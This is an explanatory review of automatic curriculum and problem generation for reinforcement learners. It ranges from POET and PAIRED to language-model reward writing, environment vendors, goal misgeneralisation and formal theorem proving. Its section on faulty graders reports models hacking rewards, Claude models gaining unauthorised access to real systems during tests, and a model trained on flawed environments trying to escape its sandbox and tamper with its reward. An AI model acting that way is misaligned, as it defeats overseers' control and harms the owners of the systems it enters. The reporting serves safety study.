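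None of these tests is conclusive alone. In a very large task space, a random sample may miss the few levels that would still help, so it is useful to also sample small edits to recently mastered levels. A fresh learner may fail on a solvable level because it had no curriculum, as POET's control walkers did. If every learner gets stuck on the same levels, they may lack information needed to solve them. Showing the learner the hidden fact, such as the correct arm of the T-maze, would test this. If its success rate jumps, further practice without that information won't help.

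When training distorts how often hidden conditions occur, the learner may not plateau, because it can keep improving on the levels it gets. Finding the distortion requires comparing each condition's frequency in training and in real use, then testing the learner at the real frequencies.

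## How much do people still have to specify?

Fixing a failing teacher often requires people to specify more. SAMPLR needs someone to supply the true probability of black ice, and R-Diverse relies on penalty thresholds that its designers chose.

The table shows who supplies each part of eight systems. "Person" means researchers fixed that part in advance, and "system" means the algorithm works it out during the run. "Model" means it comes from a network already trained on human data, such as a language model.

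| System | Task space | Reward | Choice of problems | Validity check | Prior data | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Person | Person | Person (fixed rules) | Person (score limits) | None | Person |
| PAIRED | Person | Person | System | System (the antagonist) | None | Person |
| Asymmetric self-play | Person | Person | System | System (the teacher goes first) | None | Person |
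| Hide-and-seek | Person | Person | System (opponents) and random arenas | None | None | Person |
| XLand | Person | Person | Person, tuned by the system | Person, tuned by the system | None | Person and system |
| SIMA 2 | Person, or model (Genie 3) | Model, with a person's rubric | Model | Model | Human gameplay, pretrained model | Model and person |
| OMNI-EPIC | Model, within a person's simulator | Model | Model | Model | Pretrained model | Person and model |
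| Absolute Zero | Person and model | Person | Model | Person (Python checks) | Pretrained model | Person |

Even a "system" entry depends on a human choice. PAIRED's teacher places the walls, but its designers chose its objective, which is to maximise the antagonist's lead over the learner.

In the five systems from 2017 to 2021, people defined the task space and the reward, and the learner started with no data. The three systems from 2024 and 2025 automate more, and all three start from a pretrained model. Clune's work followed the same path, from POET's hand-made obstacle settings to Enhanced POET's terrain-drawing network and then to OMNI-EPIC's language model. Each step left people less to set by hand, but the last one introduced a model trained on a vast amount of human text.

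People's role has changed least in setting the reward and in the final evaluation. They wrote the reward for six of the eight systems and helped evaluate all eight.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, offer a more exact way to count what a task needs:

x = (g, c, ρ₀, v)

POET varies the terrain, which is part of the starting conditions (ρ₀), and keeps the goal (g), constraints (c) and verifier of success (v) fixed. OMNI-EPIC's language model can write all four.

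They also ask when two environments really differ. Their measure takes the policy that best tells the environments apart and compares what it would observe in each:

distance(E, E′) = max over π of D( P(observations, actions and feedback | π, E), P(the same | π, E′) )

If a language model writes a thousand programs that all behave alike, the distance between any two is zero, however different their code. But even counting new environments this way takes some specification, because someone has to choose the policies to try, the number of steps to run them, and the measure D that compares the results.

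### Has the specification only moved?

One view is that people specify as much as before, in a different place. Zhu and colleagues, for example, did not pick their 30 training environments out of 200 by hand. GPT-5 broke 40 attempts at each environment into abilities, such as identifying the position of a target, and the researchers ended up with 72 core abilities. An algorithm then added environments one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest gain:

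gain = λ₁ × new abilities covered − λ₂ × overlap with those already chosen − λ₃ × conflict between training updates

The researchers chose the aim of covering many abilities, decided how to weigh it against overlap and conflict, and defined what counted as an ability. They also inspected GPT-5's labels and threw out the vague ones. Nobody had to decide whether a particular game belonged in the set.

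Specification that has moved into a pretrained model is also harder to inspect. Anyone can look up POET's mutation step for stump height, but a language model's criteria for what counts as interesting are not written down and may change with the next version.

The opposing view is that these methods do reduce human work. People wrote the text on the internet for purposes other than training walking robots, and one model pretrained on it can serve many domains, so each further task takes very little extra human work. Some reductions don't depend on human data. Enhanced POET's novelty measure doesn't need redesigning for each domain, and self-play produced strategies, such as box surfing, that nobody had specified.

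People now make fewer decisions per task, but the number of decisions that a whole run depends on has fallen much less. A bad reward or verifier can spoil every task that uses it. A fair test would be to move a system to an unfamiliar domain and record how many hours people spend getting it to work. PINSKY's move from walking courses to Zelda, for example, required several manual changes. Published comparisons of these systems mostly count training steps and processor hours and leave out people's time.

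### Language models that write the reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and then the search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python.
2. Each candidate trains its own learner.
3. A separate fitness function scores the learners and picks the best candidate.
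4. GPT-4 receives a summary of how each term of the winning reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

On 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts 83% of the time, with an average improvement of 52%. This result is more impressive because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. But the same fitness function guided Eureka's search and scored the final comparison.

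In Eureka, people still supplied the simulator, the task description and the fitness function. For a running robot, the fitness function may measure only forward progress. That is much easier to write than a reward that teaches running, because it can rank finished policies correctly even if it gives the learner very little guidance. Eureka generates the reward automatically and leaves the definition of success to a person. In one variant, a person watched the robot and gave written comments in place of the fitness score.

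A 2024 successor, *DrEureka*, also has the language model choose the ranges for domain randomisation, such as how much friction should vary, so that the policy carries over to a real robot. A robot dog trained this way balanced and walked on a yoga ball. People wrote the task and safety instructions, built the simulation and judged the outcome on the physical robot.

### Learning rules found by search

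The table leaves out the learning algorithm, which people designed in every row. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method that instead finds the algorithm by search and uses a second network called a meta-network.

In a hand-designed algorithm, researchers decide what the learner should predict and how each result should change its policy. A value function, for example, predicts future reward because someone defined it that way. In DiscoRL, the meta-network reads the learner's recent actions, rewards and predictions and sets targets for its policy and its predictions. The learner moves towards those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance, so the search can find its own use for them. With η for the meta-network's weights, the outer search looks for

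the η that maximises [average over environments of the return of a learner trained with rule η]

DiscoRL searched for a learning rule using 57 Atari games, and the rule it found beat existing hand-designed algorithms on that benchmark. The rule also beat published methods on Procgen, whose games were not used in the search.

People chose the games, their scores, the general form of the networks and how to measure the gap between a prediction and its target. They also kept the usual meaning of one prediction, the value of each action. The outer search, which improves the meta-network, still relies on a conventional, hand-designed reinforcement learning method.

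DiscoRL also found stronger learning rules when it used a larger and more varied set of environments. Automating the learning rule therefore increases the need for environments, and people had built all the ones DiscoRL used.

### The market in human-built environments

Commercial AI laboratories pay a lot for training problems written by people. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Actual spending at the time was probably far lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and forecast that laboratory spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026.

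Larger figures usually cover other kinds of training data too. Mercor, which hires experts to train and test AI models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the labs' data budgets will exceed $10 billion this year, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*.

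Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. Most tasks sell for between $200 and $2,000, though complex software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of the messaging program Slack at about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Mechanize, a start-up that builds coding environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, so a faulty $200 task can waste computation worth 12 times its price.

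Start-ups, older data-labelling firms and the laboratories' own staff all build environments. Fleet, a start-up that copies popular office programs, was valued at $750 million in April 2026, according to The Information. In an example from ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint to teach a model to make slides, and pay management consultants and designers to write the grading rubric. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers at Anthropic often arrange their own contracts, while OpenAI has a central data team.

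This spending suggests that models can't yet write all the problems they need. It doesn't show that automation has failed, because laboratories may want more specification as it gets cheaper. The vendors themselves show some signs of automating. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1, a smaller rival of Mercor, is moving towards data that software generates without human help. Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). But the salary figure leaves out most of its experts, who are contractors and receive about two thirds of its revenue.

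### Finding the faulty graders

Barber and Denain's interviewees most often said that a good environment resists reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. A coding agent, for example, might search for a published solution or look at later versions of the code that already contain the fix. Builders find and close such loopholes by letting models attempt the task, reading what the models did and revising the grader, often many times.

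Builders check difficulty much as the automatic teachers do. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. A task that no model solves may be impossible, so a builder can check by asking another expert to solve it without seeing the answer. PAIRED uses an antagonist for the same purpose.

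Checks of this kind mostly show that a task works. Li and colleagues found that methods for testing correctness are well established, but that researchers have done much less to measure how varied, complex and realistic environments are.

The checks can also fall behind production. At Anthropic, an automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. They reinstated the flagged environments only after repairs.

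In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a separate pause, the company then stopped using higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a monitor for attempts to break out. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review.

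Here, human reviewers decided which problems a learner could practise on. They sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

To test the effect of such environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones with known loopholes. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model misbehaved less before this training. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and it concentrated faults that would make up a small part of an ordinary training mixture, so it can't show how much they contributed to the July incidents. Anthropic suspects they played some part but says they were not the only cause.

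Impossible tasks carry a further risk for agents like these, because an agent with access to a computer can look for a way around the task, whereas an impossible maze mostly wastes time. Anthropic counts environments that can't be solved without cheating among the largest contributors to misaligned behaviour. In a later post, Anthropic reports that its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured security challenge with no permitted solution, to see what the model does when it gets stuck.

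## Does choosing a learner's training problems amount to setting goals?

Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments made a model misbehave more in tests, although nobody had asked it to. The choice of training problems can evidently change more than a learner's skill. Whether it also sets goals depends on what "goal" means, and researchers use the word for at least four things:

- The designers' purpose is what people want from the whole system, such as a robot that can walk on any terrain.
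- The teacher's objective is the score or instruction that guides its choice of problems, such as regret.
- The success condition is the test that decides whether the learner has done a particular task.
- The learner's aim is what its behaviour tends to bring about after training, including in situations it never practised.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, similarly distinguish an experimenter's "ideal objective" from the "explicit incentives" that drive the search and the "agent incentives" that emerge in the agents it produces. Their example is evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction. Humans evolved hunger because eating kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation.

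The table places four of the systems from earlier sections on this scheme.

| System | Designers' purpose | Teacher's objective | Success condition | Learner's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Finding the way through unfamiliar mazes | The antagonist's lead over the learner | Reaching the goal tile, under a rule that people wrote | Reaching the tile, as far as the test mazes show |
| AMIGo | Solving tasks with rare rewards | Goals that take at least a set number of steps | Changing a tile that the teacher picks, under a rule that people wrote | The tile it receives as input |
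| SIMA 2 | Improving in unfamiliar games | Instructions that the learner can probably follow and that advance the game | A Gemini model's score, using a rubric that people wrote | Following the instruction, or possibly just satisfying the judge |
| OMNI-EPIC | A continuing supply of interesting tasks | A task interestingly different from earlier ones | Code that a language model writes | Doing the described task, or possibly just passing the code's test |

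PAIRED's teacher can move the goal tile but can't change what counts as success. OMNI-EPIC's can.

### Is the teacher only scheduling practice?

A coach who makes a marathon runner climb hills doesn't make hill climbing the runner's goal. One can argue that a teacher algorithm that chooses a learner's training problems doesn't set the learner's goals either. PAIRED's teacher optimises the same score throughout training and drops a maze once the learner has caught up with the antagonist. After training, the developers can discard the teacher along with its aim.

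The fixed score is the weakest part of this argument. Maximising a fixed score is the textbook description of having a goal, so the score shows only that the teacher didn't choose its own goal.

Some teachers don't have a fixed score. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that open-ended systems don't optimise a fixed, explicit objective, and that their objectives can change over a system's lifetime. This claim is too broad for POET or PAIRED, whose reward rules never change. It fits OMNI-EPIC better, because each new task comes with a new reward and a new test of success.

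The claim that nothing persists is also incomplete. The teacher may be gone, but the learner keeps whatever its training problems taught it.

### Goals from outside and goals from within

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more precise definition. They start from psychology, where a goal is a mental representation of a future outcome that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. Their version for reinforcement learning is a pair:

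g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as a tile's coordinates or a sentence, and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. Under this definition, goals differ in what the learner gets rewarded for, whereas tasks can differ in any respect, including their terrain or physics.

By this definition, PAIRED's teacher mostly sets tasks, because it rearranges mazes while the reward rule stays the same. AMIGo's teacher sets goals, but only by choosing the goal description z_g from a list of tiles, since people wrote the reward function R_g. In SIMA 2, one Gemini model writes z_g as an instruction and another supplies R_g. OMNI-EPIC's language model writes both the description and the reward, so the case that it sets goals is the strongest of the four.

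Colas and colleagues call an agent "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and its own learning signals. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) describe such agents as acting in worlds without rewards and choosing their own goals, from easier to harder. A reward for novelty or surprise isn't enough to make an agent autotelic, because the agent can earn it without representing any goal.

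None of the four learners in the table is autotelic by itself. But Colas and colleagues point out that an externally directed learner can often become autotelic if the process that generates its goals becomes part of the learner. If we count AMIGo's teacher and learner as one agent, that agent comes close to setting its own goals, although people still supply its reward rule. Counting them as one agent doesn't change the computation. The boundary is harder to draw in Absolute Zero because a single network both writes and solves the problems.

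### Would the teacher act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't rely on such a boundary being obvious. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

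go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If someone now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two numbers swap. A mouse that discovers the change and starts going left is an agent, but a clockwork toy that always rolls right is not, even though it did equally well before.

A further test is to make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese, not as an end in itself.

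PAIRED's teacher passes the first test while it is still training. If long corridors stopped producing a performance gap between the antagonist and the learner, the teacher would learn to build something else, so the mazes are a means to producing that gap. PLR seems to fail the test because it would keep replaying the highest-scoring levels even if practice on them made the learner worse, and a researcher would have to change the rule.

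Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat in a similar way. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. They therefore consider the thermostat an agent only in combination with the process that created it. Similarly, they say that for most reinforcement learners the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

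This makes the definition awkward for judging a finished learner. *Discovering Agents* builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that we can treat a system as pursuing an objective when doing so helps us understand its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) stays closer to that idea by measuring how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour, which makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. It also objects that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* can find an agent in one description of a system and none in another, even when both are essentially the same causal model.

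A simple experiment based on the predictive approach is to find situations where two possible goals call for different actions and see which goal the learner's behaviour fits.

### Cheese or corner?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. A simulated mouse moves through a 13-by-13-tile maze and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. It sees the whole maze, including the cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner does as well as one that heads for the cheese.

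If the mouse still goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, it shows goal misgeneralisation, in which a learner remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A mouse that merely bumped into walls would instead lack competence.

The researchers call a level "distinguishing" if a learner could pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly at the right one. They varied α, the share of these levels in the training generator, from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Then they tested every learner on levels with the cheese placed at random.

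Two other environments used the same design. In one, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and touching the dish ends the episode even if the cheese is somewhere else. In the other, the mouse collects keys to open chests and gets a reward only for chests. Collecting every key makes sense in the usual levels, which have three keys and ten chests, but wastes time in the distinguishing levels, which have ten keys and three chests.

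### Why random sampling can miss the difference

Two theorems explain why the choice of levels should matter. Both assume that training may stop at any policy within a small margin ε of the best one.

The first concerns training for the highest average return on a fixed mixture of levels, with returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy that is good enough to end training pursues the wrong goal perfectly. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that scores zero on all of them loses at most 0.01 from its average, which training may not notice. If the share of distinguishing levels in use is β, and pursuing the wrong goal there can cost more than C, this policy's shortfall in use is

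shortfall > β × C

With β = 1 and C = 0.8, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.8 per level in use. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible on every mixture of levels from the task space. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best on every mixture meets this regret condition. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so a regret-maximising teacher would keep choosing those levels until the mouse changed its behaviour.

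The guarantee assumes that the teacher finds the levels with the highest regret, although it weakens only gradually if the teacher's levels have slightly less regret than the maximum. It also assumes that the learner can see everything relevant about the level. When some of that information is hidden, irreducible regret can make the guarantee much weaker, as in the T-maze example.

### What regret-based selection achieved

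Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two regret-based teachers, Robust PLR and ACCEL. They tested both teachers with exact regret and with an estimate, the best return ever achieved on the level minus the current average. ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse, but in the main experiments they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

| Environment | Distinguishing levels that random sampling needed | Result of regret-based selection |
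|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded with 1%, and some with less |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded with smaller shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded with 0.001% using exact regret, but did worse than random sampling using the estimate |

With exact regret, ACCEL was highly robust in all three environments at every share above zero, because distinguishing levels were far more common among the levels it replayed than in the generator. Learners that failed on the distinguishing levels had learned to navigate, but towards the wrong target, since they still did well on ordinary levels and went to the corner or the dish in the tests.

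With keys and chests, the learner seldom achieved a high return on a distinguishing level by luck, so the estimated regret was too low. ACCEL made this worse because it copied and edited levels, which produced more of the wrong ones.

Regret-based selection also failed when no distinguishing levels were available. In a separate test, ACCEL could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests when it edited levels, and it then succeeded even with α = 0. So the task space had to contain levels that revealed the mistake, and the teacher needed a way to reach them. Even some of the better learners failed to get the cheese in particular positions.

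Training longer with random sampling only partly substituted for regret-based methods. On the dish task, when distinguishing levels were very rare, random sampling did not achieve in 1.5 billion steps what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The comparison somewhat favours the regret-based methods, because they also run the learner on levels just to score them, and their training took about twice as long per run.

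Worst-case training did not work either. In the corner mazes, usually about 80% of the levels its teacher kept were unsolvable, and its learners did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Did the teacher set the mouse's goal?

All the learners in an environment had the same reward rule. Selecting different levels was enough to change whether the mouse pursued the cheese or the corner. This is good evidence that a teacher can affect a learner's aim without changing the reward rule, at least in small grid worlds.

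But the teacher did not supply the goal the mouse acquired. It calculated regret from the designers' reward, so it could find levels where the mouse earned less of that reward than it could have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on rare levels, but acknowledge that it may not be in practice. If a faulty reward were given for visiting the corner, the same teacher would look for levels where the mouse did not visit the corner.

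The mouse's aim depended on how its input was represented as well as on the levels. In the dish environment, the researchers represented the dish six times in the learner's input and the cheese only once, to make the dish more conspicuous. When they represented each once, even random sampling was fairly robust.

Choosing problems is one influence on a learner's goals but doesn't always set them. PAIRED's teacher can strengthen or weaken an aim that people have specified, while OMNI-EPIC's teacher can specify a new one in code. If that code rewards the wrong thing, regret calculated from it can't reveal the error, so someone has to check the result against the designers' purpose.

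### Does open-ended problem generation need an agent?

Ecoffet and colleagues describe biological evolution as an undirected process that produced human intelligence. POET, which doesn't plan its courses either, is a much smaller example. If both count as open-ended, the generator needn't plan or have a purpose. But Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent includes a reinforcement learning process. By the same reasoning, natural selection might qualify too, since different conditions would have produced different organisms. The claim that evolution isn't an agent therefore relies on a stricter definition, perhaps one that requires foresight.

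Ecoffet and colleagues are more concerned with control. They compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives but doesn't design the products. They then imagine two societies, one where scientists study and publish whatever they like, and one where a central agency directs research and restricts what scientists share. The free society may discover more, including new weapons, while the controlled one may discover too little. They suspect that open-ended search involves the same tension between creativity and control.

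The best reply comes from their own examples. People bred wolves into dogs, and experimenters bred tame foxes in about 30 generations, so people can steer the products of an open process afterwards. But the cane toads introduced to Australia did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. The cheese experiment is modest evidence for control, since a teacher that selected tasks with high regret made the learner pursue the intended goal more reliably. However, that teacher worked in a closed task space with a known reward, and the dispute is mainly about systems that have neither.

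In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) want to avoid agents where the stakes are high. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would help people with research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. To keep it from becoming an agent, they suggest training it on an objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the real world, or limiting it to questions about hypothetical situations. Such a system might propose problems for a learner without pursuing any outcome itself.

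But an adaptive teacher depends on feedback, so something has to give the learner a problem, observe the result and choose the next one. If a program does this automatically using the Scientist AI's suggestions, the combination may behave as an agent even if the Scientist AI alone doesn't. Kenton and colleagues show how this can happen in actor-critic learning, where one network acts and another predicts rewards. Neither network alone explains the system's influence on the world, but together they act to obtain reward. A defender of the proposal could keep a person in the loop, which would be slower, or use a simple selection rule such as PLR's, which doesn't adapt to the effects of its choices.

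Developmental robotics, which takes children as its model, offers the opposite view. Colas and colleagues report the argument that only autotelic agents, which set their own goals, can acquire skills in an open-ended way, because a learner with predefined goals can master only those goals. Children invent problems and judge for themselves whether they have solved them. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) similarly holds that learning many tasks is necessary for open-ended learning but not sufficient.

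POET is an obvious counterexample to the strong form of this view, at least until it runs out of new terrain. Its walkers acquire skills that nobody planned, even though they never choose their courses. Having the learner generate its own problems wouldn't remove this limit, because an agent can invent only goals it can represent. The developmental argument is more convincing for a robot that has to keep learning in places where it has no outside teacher.

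Whether the problem generator is separate from the learner or part of it matters a good deal for safety. Developers can switch off PAIRED's teacher before anyone uses the learner, but an autotelic agent that keeps learning in use still has its goal generator and may set itself problems whose success conditions nobody has checked.

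## Can problem generation that depends on simulators extend to real science?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, and Clune argues that a process that keeps generating environments could eventually produce general AI. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from games and other simulations, where a learner can make millions of attempts at little cost, far more than a laboratory allows.

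### The argument and its weak points

Hughes and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman AI performs a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match, so it has to find solutions that people haven't found.
2. People can benefit from those solutions and oversee the system only if they can learn from what it produces. Novelty and learnability together make the system open-ended.
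3. Training on a fixed dataset is unlikely to teach this, because records seldom capture how people make discoveries. The system has to propose ideas, test them against a source of evidence and build on the results, as scientists do.

They concede that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, but doubt that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance.

The first step is open to challenge because a system could outperform people at every existing task and then stop improving. It would surprise us for a while, which satisfies only the bounded version of their definition. Even if superhuman AI must be open-ended, generating problems in a simulator might not produce it. The third step requires a source of evidence, and a simulator can supply evidence only about the rules its programmers wrote.

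Clune expects general AI to emerge as the solution to one of a growing set of environments. He wants the generator of these environments to be "Darwin Complete", meaning it can express any possible learning environment. But the precedent he relies on, biological evolution, took place in the physical world over billions of years, so it doesn't show that a simulator would be an adequate substitute.

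### What simulators provide

The successes in earlier sections relied on four conditions that laboratory science often lacks.

| Condition | POET's walking course | Formal mathematics | Wet laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trials | Thousands per training step | Thousands per training round | Dozens a day in one robotic laboratory |
| Resets | Exact | Exact | Every sample is new, and materials and instruments vary |
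| A test of success | A score that the simulator calculates | A proof checker | A measurement that someone may have to interpret |
| A space that contains the answer | Courses that the walker's body can cross | Statements that have a proof in the formal system | Only if researchers picked the right substances and variables |

POET uses far more trials than a laboratory robot can run in the same time. With 20 walkers and 512 altered copies of each, one POET training step takes 20 × 512 = 10,240 attempts. A control run of 16,000 steps for a single walker takes about 8.2 million. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), by Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, describes a robot that carried out 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. At that rate, one POET step would take about four months, and the control run about 260 years.

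This is close to a worst case, because POET's training method is unusually wasteful. The Liverpool robot used a statistical model of its earlier results to choose each batch of experiments, and found catalyst mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. Choosing experiments adaptively can therefore work in a real laboratory. But people chose the goal and the ten variables to adjust, and the robot searched for a good mixture rather than training a general learner.

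### Formal mathematics

Proof checkers for formal languages such as Lean give mathematics most of the advantages of a simulator.

AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that mastered chess and Go by self-play. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a Gemini model translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, and trained on every proof that Lean verified.

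During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and trained on its proofs of them until it found a full solution. In examples that Rute (2024) relays from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, AlphaProof might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. Proving an easier version can earn a reward when attempts at the original earn none, and the method of proof may carry over to the original.

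AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. However, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Unlike open research questions, Olympiad problems are also known to have fairly short solutions.

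Other provers train the teacher as well. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, started with 3,323 target theorems and three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. For each unsolved target, the teacher writes a related but simpler theorem. The learner tries every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The third copy, a guide that doesn't train, scores each new theorem for relevance and clarity. The teacher's reward is

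reward = (1 − s) × q

where s is the learner's success rate on the new theorem and q is the guide's score, between 0 and 1. If the learner succeeds twice in eight attempts and the guide gives 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Theorems that the learner never proves, or that are among the easiest 30% in the batch, earn nothing.

The researchers fitted curves to the results to estimate what share of the targets each method would eventually solve. The estimate for the full method was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning. Removing the guide lowered the estimate from 67.1% to 65.5%, a small difference given that the fits vary by about 1.1%.

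The generated theorems differed much more. Without the guide, over 80% eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that or that", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These theorems were hard enough to earn a reward, and the learner could prove many of them, but it learned little about the targets from them. A teacher with no guide and no access to the targets did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. A frozen teacher, which Bailey and colleagues say AlphaProof used, helped until the learner had mastered the kinds of theorem the teacher wrote.

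After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the target theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters. This is the paper's most striking comparison, but it is less informative than it looks because the large model had only four tries at each theorem and the small one had trained on the same theorems throughout.

Chen and Li give conditions under which self-play could keep going (*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, 2026). They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, a teacher that moves randomly along the links is enough to make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. They too note that real teachers drift towards needlessly complicated theorems, and propose rewarding diversity to prevent this.

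*CompassPlay* (2026) tries another remedy on the same 3,323 targets. It starts from a target the learner has already proved and asks the teacher for a new theorem. It then compares how practice on the new theorem and practice on the known proof would each change the learner's weights. The teacher's reward increases as the directions of these two changes become more similar.

A proof checker can't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of Lean's mathematics library. The paper counts 3,776 of them as valid and non-trivial, but "non-trivial" means only that a standard automatic proof tool failed to prove them.

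### Generated tasks in machine-learning research

Machine-learning experiments also run on computers, so a program can generate research tasks much as it generates mazes. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a generator, DiscoGen, which covers 14 areas, from image classification to unsupervised environment design itself.

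DiscoGen divides a working program into modules, such as the loss function and the network architecture, and blanks out some of them. An AI agent has to write the missing modules. It can run experiments on one group of datasets, and DiscoGen then scores the finished algorithm on others that the agent hasn't seen. With m modules, d datasets and b versions of the code, an area usually contains

6 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

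tasks. The 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two ways of starting. The last bracket counts the ways to use each dataset for development, for testing or not at all, with at least one in each of the first two groups. Greenhouse gas prediction has two modules, four datasets and one version, which gives 6 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks.

The total is about 99 billion, but one area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, accounts for 98% of it. The median area has about 60,000. As in XLand, most of this number comes from recombining the same parts.

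Goldie and colleagues tested three openly available language models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 71% of attempts when it had to write one module and 41% when it had to write them all. On the unseen datasets, its rating was 998 on the scale used in chess, compared with 1,144 for the standard modules that DiscoGen had removed. A gap that size would normally mean the standard code wins about 70% of the time. The agents could have matched the standard code by writing out well-known methods.

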